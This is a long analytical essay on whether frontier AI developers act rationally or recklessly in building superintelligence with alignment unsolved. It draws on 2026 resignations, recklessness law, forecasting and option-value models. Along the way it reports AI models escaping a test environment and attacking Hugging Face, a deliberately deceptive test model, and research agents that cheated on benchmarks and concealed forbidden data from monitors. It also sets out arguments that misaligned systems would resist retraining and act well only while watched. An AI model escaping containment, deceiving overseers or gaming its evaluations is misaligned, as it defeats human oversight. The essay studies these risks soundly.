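# When Going Ahead With a Technology Whose Safety Problems Are Unsolved Is Rational, and When It Is Reckless

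## The charge that AI developers contradict themselves

Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI systems, include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. In May 2023 the chief executives of all three signed a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of human extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and their companies kept building these systems. In *AI CEOs sign statement warning they’re ushering in ‘risk of extinction’* (2023), IT Brew quoted the Gartner analyst Avivah Litan, who called the statement unprecedented because entrepreneurs were telling the public that their own technology might wipe out humanity. She said they kept going because of competition.

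Critics call this conduct contradictory or reckless. Both charges raise the question, older than AI, of when anyone may go ahead with a technology that has an unsolved safety problem. A safety problem is unsolved if, at the time of the decision, the technology has a known way of causing serious harm and there is no tested remedy for it.

### What the developers are trying to build

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. No such system exists. The route to it most discussed in the present dispute is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. AI systems already do some of this work. Mint reported that Claude, Anthropic's model, accounted for more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026. People still take part, but if they stopped, each generation of systems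 could design the next faster than anyone could examine it.

Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers intend, including when they cannot check its work. That last condition causes most of the difficulty. In a common training method, people rate a system's answers, and developers adjust the system towards the answers the raters liked. This works as long as the raters can tell good answers from bad. *What is superalignment and why are AI researchers raising concerns?* (Singh, 2026) describes how the supervisors of a much more capable system may be unable to evaluate its reasoning, or to notice when its behaviour departs from what they wanted.

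The argument that AI is dangerous starts from how these systems acquire their goals. Developers train a system until it behaves as they like, rather than writing its goals in code. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has called the result "more akin to something grown than something made" (quoted in Albergotti, 2025, *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*). A system with the intended goal and one that merely behaves well under observation can earn the same ratings. This matters little while the system is weak, because people notice bad behaviour when it occurs and retrain the system. But a superintelligence with an unintended goal would have reason to resist, because retraining would interfere with almost any goal it had. It would also be better at evading retraining than people are at imposing it.

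It is hard to test whether training removes deception from a model, as an early experiment at Anthropic illustrates. Vox, in *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity*, described a 2023 meeting at which the researcher Evan Hubinger presented a deliberately deceptive version of Claude, with a public goal, such as answering helpfully, and a hidden goal of using the word "paperclip" as often as possible. Hubinger wanted to know whether standard training would remove the deception. His colleague Jared Kaplan pointed out that it might, simply because naive deception is inefficient. Hubinger worried that such a result would prove little, since the team might only have failed to build a good enough deceiver.

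Less capable systems have already escaped containment. In 2026, a handful of OpenAI's models coordinated an escape from a secure test environment and attacked the research platform Hugging Face. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that their developers did not detect it at the time. The incident is evidence that containment can fail, but it is much weaker evidence of a risk of extinction. The case for that risk still rests on the argument above.

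### The resignations and the statement

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had worked on training models at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, announced that he was leaving Anthropic. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that they were "racing straight to self-improving ...". *Someone Should Maybe Do Something About the AI Apocalypse, Right?* in The New Republic quoted him as saying that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and insisting that this was not a marketing stunt. According to Chivers (2026), in *AI researchers say industry is ‘gambling with our lives’*, Coxon said that Anthropic races to get there first because it believes it is the only responsible laboratory.

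Hubinger, now the head of alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and estimated a more than 10% chance that AI could kill all humans within the next decade. In the rest of the message, printed in Axios's *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, he wrote that he thought the company was doing what it could, but that it had no plan so far "to solve alignment for superintelligence" and was not clearly on course to find one. He later specified that he was worried about superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement, which he said was happening faster than the company had thought. Fortune (2026) reported that Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, also wrote in support.

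The Next Web's article *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* pointed out that Hubinger's number is a personal estimate rather than a company forecast, that subjective probabilities of unprecedented events are not measurements, and that many serious researchers put the figure far lower. The exchange does show, however, that the person responsible for the work believes the danger is real and that there is no remedy yet.

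Three days after Coxon's announcement, Joe Benton published *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*. He had left two weeks earlier for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems independently. Benton (2026) wrote that people might share the world with agents smarter than any human within a couple of years, and that "humanity may not survive this transition". He blamed the structure of the industry more than any one firm, arguing that every frontier company underinvests in safety because falling behind would be too damaging. Benton, who had worked under Hubinger, also wrote that Hubinger means it when he gives a figure above 10%, in a passage reproduced by Hindustan Times in *'We may not survive this'*.

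The Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit behind the 2023 sentence, published the best-known version of the charge, *The MisAnthropic Statement*, on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's initial public offering. Its signatories say that Anthropic warns of self-improving AI that could concentrate power and escape human control, "yet races to build it first". They add that the company uses its reputation for safety to court investors, employees and the public, even though it has weakened its pledges and lobbied for rules that suit it. They call on readers to reject its "reckless attempt to amass power in the name of the greater good". The National counted at least 80 signatories at launch, including the Turing Award winner Judea Pearl. The Center later reported more than 1,000 in *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*.

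The length of the list means less than it seems to, because the signatories agree in their verdict on Anthropic but not on the principle that would support it. Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and wants the race halted, signed. So did Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement for building AI as fast as possible. According to Dellinger (2026), in *The Accelerationists Are Trying to Stop Anthropic*, Verdon objects to the company's power, and in particular to the chance that it will lock its rivals into safety requirements. He can hardly believe that people should stop building what they cannot make safe. Refusals to sign are also hard to interpret. The open-model advocate Nathan Lambert thinks Anthropic seeks power but still found the wording too strong, while Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center, reported that numerous safety groups agreed in private and feared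 for their funding.

### Four claims and a missing premise

The statement mixes several accusations. Breaking a pledge is one thing, and using a good name to sell shares is another. The accusation of contradiction has a narrower core, which four claims capture:

1. Superintelligence may come soon.
2. Nobody yet knows how to make it safe.
3. A failure could be catastrophic, up to the death of everyone.
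4. We are going on with building it.

Developers or their senior staff have said something close to each of these claims. On timing, Hubinger has remarked on the pace of self-improvement, and OpenAI has announced that it reached its goal of an "automated research intern". On the missing remedy, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, agrees with Hubinger. He wrote that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. On catastrophe, three chief executives signed the one-sentence statement of 2023. On continuing development, Anthropic told investors in its share filing of a "virtuous cycle" in which each version of Claude helps to build the next.

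The claims come from different people, which already weakens the charge of contradiction, since a chief scientist does not contradict himself when a colleague disagrees with him. But even if one speaker held all four, they would not contradict one another, because they can all be true together. Suppose a man is about to jump from the fourth floor of a burning building. The jump will come soon, he knows no safe way to land, the landing may kill him, and he jumps. These statements are consistent, since three describe his circumstances and the last reports what he does about them.

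To show a contradiction, the critic has to add a principle, such as that one should not build what one cannot yet make safe. Together with claim 2, this principle implies that the developer should not be building superintelligence. That conclusion is still consistent with claim 4, because people often do what they should not, and may say so. Coxon's complaint that the companies believe in the danger and race anyway fits that pattern. The developer contradicts itself only if it accepts the principle and also maintains that it is right to go on.

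So the dispute is about the principle, which is too blunt as stated. Safety comes in degrees, and "build" covers both the models of 2026 and a superintelligence that nobody has. A company may be working on today's models while the unsolved problem belongs to superintelligence. A more defensible rule would forbid building what one cannot yet make safe unless certain conditions hold, and a developer could then answer that those conditions do hold. A 2023 forum post, *Labs should be explicit about why they are building AGI*, listed several such answers (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that equals people at most tasks). Those answers and their later variants come down to four.

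One reply is that the problem will be solved in time. Anthropic has long held that safety research needs the most advanced models, so building them is part of finding the solution. Pachocki suggests automated AI researchers that would work on alignment and improve step by step, with people still involved. This reply accepts that claim 2 is true today but assumes it will become false before a solution is needed.

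Another possibility is that failures can be corrected. Developers rely on this more in practice than in argument. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic paused some evaluations after the break-outs of summer 2026 while they added monitoring and guardrails. But in remarks carried by The New Indian Express, Benton objected that the public learned of the Hugging Face attack only because the agents had reached the open internet, and that a company could lose control of its systems without anyone outside knowing. In that case, outsiders could not help correct the failure.

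The reply that developers give most openly is that not building would be worse. According to Exame's *'A Anthropic não é uma empresa de IA segura'* (2026), Anthropic argued when it dropped its pledge to pause unilaterally that if it alone stopped, developers with weaker protections might set the pace. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, makes the same argument about the United States, saying "the Chinese won't pause." Developers who give this reply accept all four claims, which makes it the most candid of the replies. But every competitor can say the same about every other, and each may be right about its own choice even if all of them would prefer a general halt. Pachocki hopes for voluntary slowdowns and international coordination for roughly this reason.

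The last reply is that the danger may be overstated. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, accused Clark in 2025 of fear-mongering to achieve regulatory capture, and The New Republic's writer suspects that talk of doom excites investors. Albergotti, who has spent years weighing corporate claims, judged that Clark and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, were not faking. Researchers disagree widely about the danger, but whoever is right, a developer cannot use this reply while it keeps publishing the warnings, because the reply removes the tension by giving up claim 3. If the company never believed claim 3, it has misled people rather than contradicted itself.

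### Rational, justifiable, reckless

Any of these replies would make the position coherent, but a coherent plan can still rest on a false belief about how fast alignment research will go. The request in the 2023 forum post is harder to meet, because each company would have to state why it builds AI and name the specific, verifiable observations that would make it strongly consider stopping. If no observation could count against a company's reason, outsiders have no way to check it.

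"Justified" could also mean several things. The weakest is that going ahead is rational for whoever is choosing, given their own beliefs and aims. Hubinger's 10% is easy to misuse here because it is an overall chance of catastrophe, while a single developer's decision depends on how much going ahead changes that chance. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance is 10% if the developer goes ahead. If stopping would make it 12%, because a more careless rival would take the lead, then going ahead lowers the risk by two percentage points. If stopping would make it 4%, going ahead adds six. Hubinger's sentence is compatible with both cases. A company also weighs more than the risk. Anthropic raised over $81 billion in its share offering, so going ahead could be rational for the firm and its shareholders even if it made catastrophe more likely.

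A choice may therefore be rational for the chooser and still not be justifiable to those exposed to it. Most of the people whom a catastrophe would kill hold no shares in the companies and had no vote. Benton's central demand concerns what can be justified to them. He does not think it acceptable to develop a technology with potentially extinction-level risks without greater public oversight, and he wants companies to disclose their progress towards self-improvement, report incidents and near-misses, and submit to independent checks. By November 2026, four advocacy groups had gone further and sued five of the companies. A choice may also be irrational for the chooser but justifiable to the others it affects. For example, a volunteer who enters a collapsing mine to look for survivors may be taking a foolish risk with his own life, but the people he is trying to save have no complaint against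 him.

Recklessness is a third verdict, and it has a usable legal definition. Under section 2.02(2)(c) of the *Model Penal Code*, a model statute on which many American states have drawn, a person acts recklessly when he "consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk" that his conduct will cause the harm. Given what he knew and was trying to do, the disregard must also be a "gross deviation" from how a law-abiding person would behave in his situation. Open Textbooks for Hong Kong divides the test into two questions: whether the person himself knew of the risk, and whether a reasonable person would have considered it justified. His opinion of himself does not settle the second question.

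Admitting a 10% risk of harm helps to prove recklessness, but not the neighbouring grades of fault. Someone who acts "knowingly" is practically certain that the harm will follow, and 10% is far below that. Someone who acts negligently should have been aware of the risk and was not. Suppose two developers build the same machine, and one says there is a one-in-ten chance that it kills everyone, while the other sincerely believes that it is harmless. The first has supplied the evidence that he was aware of the risk, which is usually the hard part of proving recklessness, and nobody can accuse him of failing to notice it. The second cannot be reckless under this definition, because he disregards no risk that he is aware of; at worst he is negligent. Under the Code, ignorance of fact is a defence whenever it rules out the state of mind that the offence requires.

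This result is uncomfortable because it gives companies a motive to warn less. It also leaves open whose knowledge counts. Hubinger spoke for himself, and his employer may not share his estimate. But the Code's "person" can include a corporation, and the chief executives of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed the extinction warning in 2023, so they would struggle to claim they were unaware of the risk.

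Awareness of the risk is only half of the test for recklessness. The Hawaii State Legislature's *Commentary on §702-206* includes the explanation of the Code's Reporter that a person can create even a substantial risk without being reckless if he is pursuing a proper purpose, as a surgeon might. A surgeon who warns that an operation may well kill the patient has admitted as much as Hubinger has. Whether he is reckless depends on how the patient would fare without the operation, whether there was a safer treatment or time to look for one, and whether the patient agreed.

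## The chance that a safety problem is solved in time

Developers who expect to solve alignment in time are predicting that somebody will find a working solution before anybody builds a system dangerous enough to need it. Nobody knows when either will happen. A forecast of alignment research is therefore of little use without a forecast of how fast capability will grow. If the dangerous system is built first, it might still behave well even though nobody knows how to align it, but people would be relying on luck to avoid a catastrophe.

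### Two uncertain dates

The simplest model gives each date a constant rate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the solution takes ten years on average and the dangerous capability takes five. Suppose also that each is as likely to arrive next year as in any later year, however long people have already waited. The solution then arrives at a rate of 0.1 per year and the capability at 0.2. At every moment the capability is twice as likely to arrive as the solution, so the chance that the solution comes first is

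0.1 / (0.1 + 0.2) = 1/3.

A solution that takes twice as long on average can still come first this often because both waits vary a great deal. Half of all waits with an average of ten years end within seven, and about one in seven waits with an average of five years lasts more than ten.

Now suppose companies or governments slow capability research until the dangerous system takes ten years on average to arrive. The chance of a solution in time rises to one in two. If safety productivity, which is how much a given amount of safety research lowers the chance of catastrophe, also doubles, the solution takes five years on average and the chance rises to two in three.

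Assuming constant rates favours the slower side. The assumption suits a search for one missing idea, which somebody might have at any time. But if the work has several stages that must be done in order, good and bad luck partly cancel out, and the slower side wins less often. The last column of the table shows the results when each side has four successive stages and the same average total time as before.

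| Average years to the solution | Average years to the capability | Chance of a solution in time, one stage each | Chance with four stages each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 33% | 17% |
| 10 | 10 | 50% | 50% |
| 5 | 10 | 67% | 83% |

In both versions, the chance depends on the ratio of the speed of safety research to the speed of capability research. If building the most advanced models doubles both speeds, the chance is unchanged. Anthropic's argument that safety research needs these models therefore works only if building them speeds up safety research more than capability research, or if rivals would have reached the dangerous capability just as soon anyway.

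### Problems whose principle is missing

How much to trust such rates depends on the problem. When people know the principle of a solution but still have to make it work, they can list the remaining tasks, test components and compare their schedule with those of earlier projects. Engineers could do this even with a stubborn fault such as the unstable combustion in Apollo's main engine, because they could provoke it on a test stand and see whether a change had cured it. Engineers' schedules are often too optimistic, but enough projects have been finished to show roughly by how much.

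For other problems, nobody knows even the principle of a solution, as with a disease whose cause is unknown. Forecasters cannot count the remaining steps because nobody knows what they are. Slow progress could mean that the problem is very hard, or only that few people have worked on it. Past discoveries are a biased guide, since people remember the problems that were solved. There may also be no solution. If the chance of that is one half, the one-in-three chance above falls to one in six, and slowing the technology cannot raise it above one half.

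Some alignment problems can be solved by ordinary trial and error, which is how developers have fixed many faults in existing models. Others need breakthroughs, and predicting when those will happen is mostly guesswork. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), for example, called for "new scientific and technical breakthroughs" to supervise systems much smarter than people.

Holden Karnofsky's estimate depends on how much time researchers have. One hope he discusses in *High-level hopes for AI alignment*, on his blog Cold Takes, is that researchers will learn to read an AI system's internal workings well enough to tell whether it is deceiving them. He expected success at a basic version of this if transformative AI was several decades away, and put the chance at about 50/50 if it was less than a decade away. He also had little sympathy for anyone who put the overall odds of an AI takeover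 below 10% or above 90%. A range that wide fairly reflects how little the evidence settles, but it gives a developer little to plan with.

### Knowing that the problem is solved

A solution doesn't help someone deciding whether to switch a system on if nobody can recognise that it works. OpenAI allowed for this in a footnote to its 2023 announcement, which counted the problem as solved only once evidence had convinced the machine learning and safety community. The outcome of the race therefore depends on when a convincing solution arrives, which could be well after a working one does.

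Suppose a developer thinks there is a one-in-three chance that its new system is aligned. It has a test that passes 95% of aligned systems but also 30% of misaligned ones. Out of 300 such systems, 100 are aligned, and 95 of those pass. The other 200 are misaligned, and 60 of them pass. So 95 of the 155 systems that pass, or about 61%, are aligned. Passing the test raises the chance that the developer's system is aligned, but almost two in five of the systems that pass are misaligned.

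Even if the test passed every sound system, the figure would rise only to about 63%. Cutting the share of unsound systems that pass from 30% to 5% would instead raise it to about 90%. Five passes in a row on the original test would raise it above 99% if the errors were independent. But if an unsound system passes because it is good at appearing safe, it will probably pass the next test for the same reason, so extra passes add little evidence.

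Retraining a system after it fails a safety test can make a later pass weaker evidence that the system is sound. Suppose the developer retrains and retests after each failure, up to three tests in all, and the retraining changes how the system performs on the test without making it sounder. An unsound system then has about a 66% chance of passing at least once, and after a pass the developer can be only 43% confident that the system is sound.

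These percentages are invented, and nobody knows the true false-pass rate for a superintelligence. Karnofsky gives reasons to expect it to be high. He compares the problem to professional cycling, where Lance Armstrong looked unusually clean because he hid his drug use so well. A model that recognises a test can likewise behave well until the test is over. Nobody can cleanly test in advance whether a system that behaves well while people are in control will still do so once it could take control itself.

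### What a risk ceiling and a deadline would require

If the chance of success depends on the ratio of two speeds, a government could try to change the ratio. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, written by a group that forecasts AI development, proposes four ways to do this:

- The government could impose a temporary pause on improving frontier models, during which companies would use all their computing power, or compute, to serve customers.
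- It could set minimum shares of compute, for example 70% for customers and 25% for safety research. Companies would publish the results of the safety work, so that they would gain little by passing off capability research as safety.
- It could let companies use only older models to do AI research, for instance models that finished training at least nine months earlier.
- It could cap the risk itself, at perhaps a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per company per month, with independent assessors estimating the risk.

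The group thinks the cap on risk would be best if assessors could apply it competently, since it rewards a company for slowing down only when that makes things safer. It also notes that the example cap is lax compared with American aviation rules, which allow a one-in-a-billion chance of a catastrophic failure per flight hour.

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models these proposals in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026). Gan asks whether a regulator can promise both to keep the danger below a ceiling and to keep the delay within a deadline when nobody knows how productive safety research is. This is an unrefereed working paper from November 2026. Its main inputs are judgments that the AI Futures Project offered as examples, saying it was "highly uncertain", and Gan does not present the results as estimates.

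The model covers the period between an AI that fully automates software engineering and an AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all intellectual tasks. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months and carries a 75% chance that people irreversibly lose control. A laboratory uses 50% of its compute for capability research, 5% for safety research and 45% to serve customers. Its total compute doubles every six months. The AI also speeds up the research as it improves, so by the end a given amount of compute advances capability ten times as fast as at the start. Capability rises slowly for a year and then quickly, and three quarters of the risk falls in the last three months.

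Safety research builds up knowledge that reduces the danger from every later model. With the usual 5% of compute, a month of research removes 8.3% of all later danger. Devoting all compute to safety gives safety research 20 times as much compute but makes learning only about 2.7 times as fast, because Gan assumes that returns diminish and that half of the learning needs no dedicated compute.

The danger itself has two parts. State hazard accrues with the time spent at one capability level, because a model in use has more chances to do harm the longer it is in use. Step hazard comes with each advance to a higher level, because nobody yet knows the properties of the new model. The distinction comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose later work *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) weighs safety progress against the costs of waiting. Gan writes the danger per month as

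hazard = (state hazard + step hazard × speed of advance) × e^(−S),

where S is the stock of safety knowledge. Adding about 0.69 to S halves the hazard. Hazards accumulate over time: 1% a month for a year adds up to 0.12, which means a probability of about 11%.

Slowing down therefore adds state hazard, because it spreads the same advance over more months, and leaves the total step hazard unchanged. But as Gan's companion paper *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) explains, slower progress also lowers the danger by giving knowledge more time to build up before each level. If safety research achieved nothing, this gain would disappear, and minimum compute shares would raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points in Gan's scenario.

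In the scenario, the regulator's ceiling is a hazard of about 1.6% a month for each of three companies, or 4.92% a month in total. Without any safety knowledge, the final model's state hazard would be about 57 times the ceiling, so the laboratory would have to halve it 5.8 times. If the laboratory puts all its compute into safety, and safety research is as productive as assumed in Gan's scenario, each halving takes 2.9 months and the full reduction takes about 17. The deadline is a year, because the AI Futures Project guesses that China would need about that long to catch up if American companies stopped.

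The laboratory has 30 months, 18 for development at full speed and 12 more that the deadline allows. But if safety research were half as productive as assumed, the same knowledge would take about 34 months, and no plan could meet both the ceiling and the deadline. The break-even point is 0.57 times the assumed productivity. However it writes the rules, a regulator can honestly guarantee both only if it can rule out a productivity below that point.

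Even 0.57 of the assumed productivity is too low in practice, because it leaves no compute for development. In Gan's workable plan, the laboratory puts everything into safety research for a year and holds capability constant. Its total compute quadruples in that year, so it can then repeat the original full-speed development path with 12.5% of its compute instead of 50%, and give the rest to safety. Every advance arrives exactly a year late. With this plan, the laboratory can keep both promises if productivity is at least 0.69 of the assumed value. At that level, the chance of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed in the original scenario. Customers get nothing until month 30, and over five years they lose 13% of the value of the service.

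The contrast between 8% and 75% depends on an assumed productivity of safety research, which nobody measured. The AI Futures Project guessed that a good regime of risk assessment would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 40%. Gan treated that regime as a one-year pause at the start and calculated how productive safety research would have to be for the pause to have that effect. So the model cannot serve as evidence that safety research works, but it can show how much would have to be true for a given promise to hold.

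The 0.57 and 0.69 stay the same when the scenario is rerun with a 25%, 10% or 5% chance of catastrophe instead of 75%, as long as the ceiling is lowered in proportion. This matters because many forecasters put the chance far below 75%. The results are more sensitive to whether knowledge gained on early models still applies as capability rises. If half of it is lost, learning first and replaying needs more than the full assumed productivity. Safety knowledge also grows steadily in the model, which fits the engineering part of alignment better than the part that still needs a breakthrough, because a laboratory could spend the whole year of learning without finding one.

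Gan and the AI Futures Project disagree about when to slow down, and this too depends on whether knowledge fades. The AI Futures Project wants most of the extra time late in the process, when smarter AI systems can help with the safety work. In Gan's main scenario, a one-year pause works best at the very beginning, when it cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 15%, because early knowledge protects everything that follows. A later start is better only if better models make safety research more productive and early knowledge also fades. If productivity triples and half of the knowledge is lost, the best time to start is month nine, but this is only slightly better than pausing immediately, with a 27% chance of catastrophe instead of 30%.

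### What the record says about safety productivity

All this depends on how much danger a month of safety research removes, which no one has measured directly. Gan reports Amodei's argument that current models make safety research far more productive than it was a few years ago, and replies that this is a reason for optimism but not a number a regulator can rely on. There are two pieces of indirect evidence, one historical and one recent.

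In July 2023 OpenAI created a team called Superalignment, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence within four years. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the compute it had already secured, spread over those four years. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reports that OpenAI disbanded the team less than a year later, in May 2024, after both leaders had left, and moved its roughly 25 remaining members to other work. Half a dozen sources told Kahn that the team never received anything close to the promised share and that managers repeatedly refused its requests for more. One of them said that nobody had defined how to calculate the 20%. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions, but Leike wrote publicly that his team had at times struggled for compute.

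The planned effort never took place, so the episode is weak evidence of how hard alignment is and better evidence of how much effort to expect. Anyone who had forecast progress in 2023 from the announced budget would have been too optimistic, even if they had judged the science correctly. How fast a solution arrives depends on what companies actually spend on safety, and OpenAI could revise that share every quarter. Gan's assumption of diminishing returns weakens this point a little, since raising the safety share from 5% to 20% in his scenario makes learning only 50% faster.

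The recent evidence points the other way. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested how well AI agents could do alignment research. The agents, built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, worked on ten known failures, including deception, flattering users by agreeing with their mistakes, and complying with disguised harmful requests. Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained a small model with it for about half an hour, checked the score and tried again. The agents never saw the test questions and could not copy a stronger model's behaviour into the small one. Any method that clearly damaged the small model's general abilities was rejected.

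The agents improved the scores on all ten failures. According to Anthropic's summary, their methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect one. The gains carried over to a test the agents had not worked on, to models up to 4.7 times larger, and almost always to simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. In another trial, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8 and closed 65% of the gap within 60 hours. The version Anthropic released had closed 72%.

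Chen and colleagues also collected ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, who had up to eight hours each. The best agent methods beat the best human ideas on all seven failures for which people submitted ideas. The comparison was tilted in the agents' favor, because the people could not test and revise their ideas, while each agent result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, some of which would have scored well by luck. The agents' lower cost is less open to doubt, since an agent costs about $4 an hour to run and the researchers were paid $150 an hour.

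The experiment measures productivity on problems that already have a good test. Chen and colleagues chose them for that reason, and contrasted them with tasks where success is hard to judge, such as supervising systems that are smarter than their supervisors. The paper was first titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, and a later version narrowed the claim by dropping "Reliably" and adding "Well-characterized". Anthropic adds that some failures may be too rare or too new to have a benchmark, and that nobody checked whether the improvements survive extensive further training. Closing 85% of the gap on a deception benchmark, as the agents did on average, is therefore not the same as removing 85% of the danger from a deceptive superintelligence. The result makes it more plausible that the engineering part of alignment will go quickly, but leaves the part where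 success is hard to judge about as uncertain as before.

### Using AI to solve alignment

These agents are an early form of a plan that several developers now rely on. In 2023, OpenAI set out its plan to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability, run it on vast amounts of compute, and have it align more capable systems step by step. AI systems would help people judge work too difficult for them to judge alone. Other automated tools would search the automated researcher for bad behaviour and for signs of trouble in its internal workings. The team would also deliberately train some misaligned models to test whether its methods caught them. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) gives a more urgent reason for automating this work, which is that AI now speeds up capability research and alignment research may need the same help to keep up.

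The obvious objection is that the plan is circular. To trust an AI's solution to alignment, people would need to know that the AI was not deceiving them, which is much of what the solution was supposed to establish. The South China Morning Post reported that when OpenAI announced the plan, the safety advocate Connor Leahy objected more bluntly that an AI of human ability could run amok before anyone got it to solve the safety problem.

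Defenders reply that the first automated researcher does not have to be a superintelligence. Aligning a system slightly more capable than its supervisors is easier than aligning one that far exceeds them, and if each generation can align the next, nobody has to align a far more capable system in one step. The early systems might not need to be fully aligned. Karnofsky suggests that developers could limit them, for instance by giving them only short-term goals or by leaving human psychology out of their training, so that they could do research but not manipulate people. Checking a proposal can also be easier than inventing it. If an agent suggests a training method and a reliable benchmark shows that it works, the agent's aims matter much less.

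This answers the objection that the argument is strictly circular, but only for work that people can check. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, a monitoring model found cheating in 39 of about 1,600 runs, or 2.4%. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance, and some concealed that they had used forbidden data. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of the cheating, because the agents still tend to reveal such attempts in their written reasoning, but it warns that future models may not.

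*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that the plan is dangerous even if the agents are not trying to sabotage anything. Some of the work, such as assessing whether a system is safe overall, has no clear standard of success, and human judgment on it is systematically flawed. Agents trained on human data will make mistakes on such tasks, and people will find those mistakes harder to spot than the ones in human research. The agents could therefore produce a persuasive argument that a badly misaligned system is safe. In the earlier example, the plan may produce many more candidate solutions without lowering the share of unsound ones that pass below 30%.

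The risk of failure grows with the number of AI generations. If each generation has a 95% chance of aligning the next one correctly, and the errors are independent, the chance that ten handovers in a row succeed is about 60%. People could recover from a failed handover if they noticed it in time, so the overall chance of success depends as much on the quality of the checks as on the skill of the AI researchers.

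Karnofsky points out that AI systems able to do alignment research might be equally able to make AI more capable, so the plan also needs developers to put safety work first. If they do not, and automation triples the speed of both kinds of research, the solution still has a one-in-three chance of arriving first in the model with constant rates of 0.1 and 0.2. But suppose people need another year to check a solution before they can rely on it, and automation does not shorten that year. The chance of having a checked solution in time is then about 27% at the original speeds, and about 18% when both kinds of research run three times as fast.

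## Whether a failure can be undone, and what waiting teaches

If nobody solves a safety problem in time and the technology fails, much depends on whether people can recover. A failure they can reverse does some harm, but they can learn from it what to fix. If a failure would be final, they may have good reason to delay even a gamble that is favourable on average, as long as they expect to learn something by waiting. Economists studying forests worked out the conditions for this in the 1970s.

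### The value of waiting to learn

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, asked how a government should decide whether to develop wild land without knowing how much people will value it later. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, gives their example of a government that can keep a virgin redwood forest for recreation or open it to loggers. If it keeps the forest this year, it can still log it next year, but if it logs now, it cannot get the forest back. When a step is irreversible and people will know more later, a positive expected value is not enough reason to take the step now. Claude Henry published the same result in 1974.

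Suppose a technology can run for two periods. There is a 95% chance that it is safe, in which case it yields 10 in each period. Otherwise it causes a single loss of 300, which nobody can undo. Going ahead now has an expected value of

(0.95 × 20) − (0.05 × 300) = 4.

That is better than never building it, which is worth 0. But suppose the decision-makers can wait one period and will then know for certain whether the technology is safe. They build it only if it is safe, and then collect 10 in the second period. Waiting is worth 0.95 × 10 = 9.5, more than twice as much as going ahead now, because it gives up a likely gain of 10 to avoid an unlikely loss of 300.

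With these payoffs, going ahead has a positive expected value whenever the chance of harm is below 6.25%, but it beats waiting only when that chance is below about 3.2%. If the chance is between those two figures, people should wait, even though going ahead has a positive expected value.

Economists call the worth of keeping a choice open until more is known its option value. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, shows that it always has the same form:

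option value = E[max(build, don't build)] − max(E[build], E[don't build]),

where E is an average over the possible states of the world. The first term is what people can expect if they choose after learning the truth. In the example, this is 9.5. The second is what they can expect if they have to choose on present knowledge. Building in the second period without learning anything would be worth 9.5 − 15 = −5.5, so they would not build, and would get 0. The option value is therefore 9.5. It can never be negative, because people can always ignore what they learn.

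Going ahead can still be better than waiting. In *Quasi-Option Value*, Fisher and Hanemann (1985) criticised another economist for confusing the option value with the net advantage of waiting, which is only 5.5 in the example because waiting means giving up the 4 from going ahead now. They also quoted Arrow and Fisher's warning that an irreversible action may still be worth taking. Irreversibility reduces the benefits of acting, and people then weigh the reduced benefits against the costs as usual.

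The result also depends on people learning something while they wait. If they learn nothing, going ahead now is worth 4 and waiting is worth 0, so anyone who thinks the gamble is worth taking should take it at once. In practice, people usually learn something by waiting, but not everything. Suppose waiting might expose a dangerous technology but would never raise a false alarm about a safe one. Waiting is then better than going ahead now only if it would expose more than about 63% of dangerous technologies. Someone who proposes a pause in AI development therefore needs to say what people would learn during it, and a developer who rejects the pause needs to explain why people would learn so little.

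Now suppose that people can withdraw the technology if it fails, with a total loss of 15 instead of 300. Going ahead now is worth (0.95 × 20) − (0.05 × 15) = 18.25. Waiting is still worth 9.5. It gives up as much as before but now prevents only a small loss.

| Can people undo a failure? | What does waiting teach? | Going ahead now | Waiting one period |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | The truth | 4 | 9.5 |
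| No | Nothing | 4 | 0 |
| Yes, at a loss of 15 | The truth | 18.25 | 9.5 |

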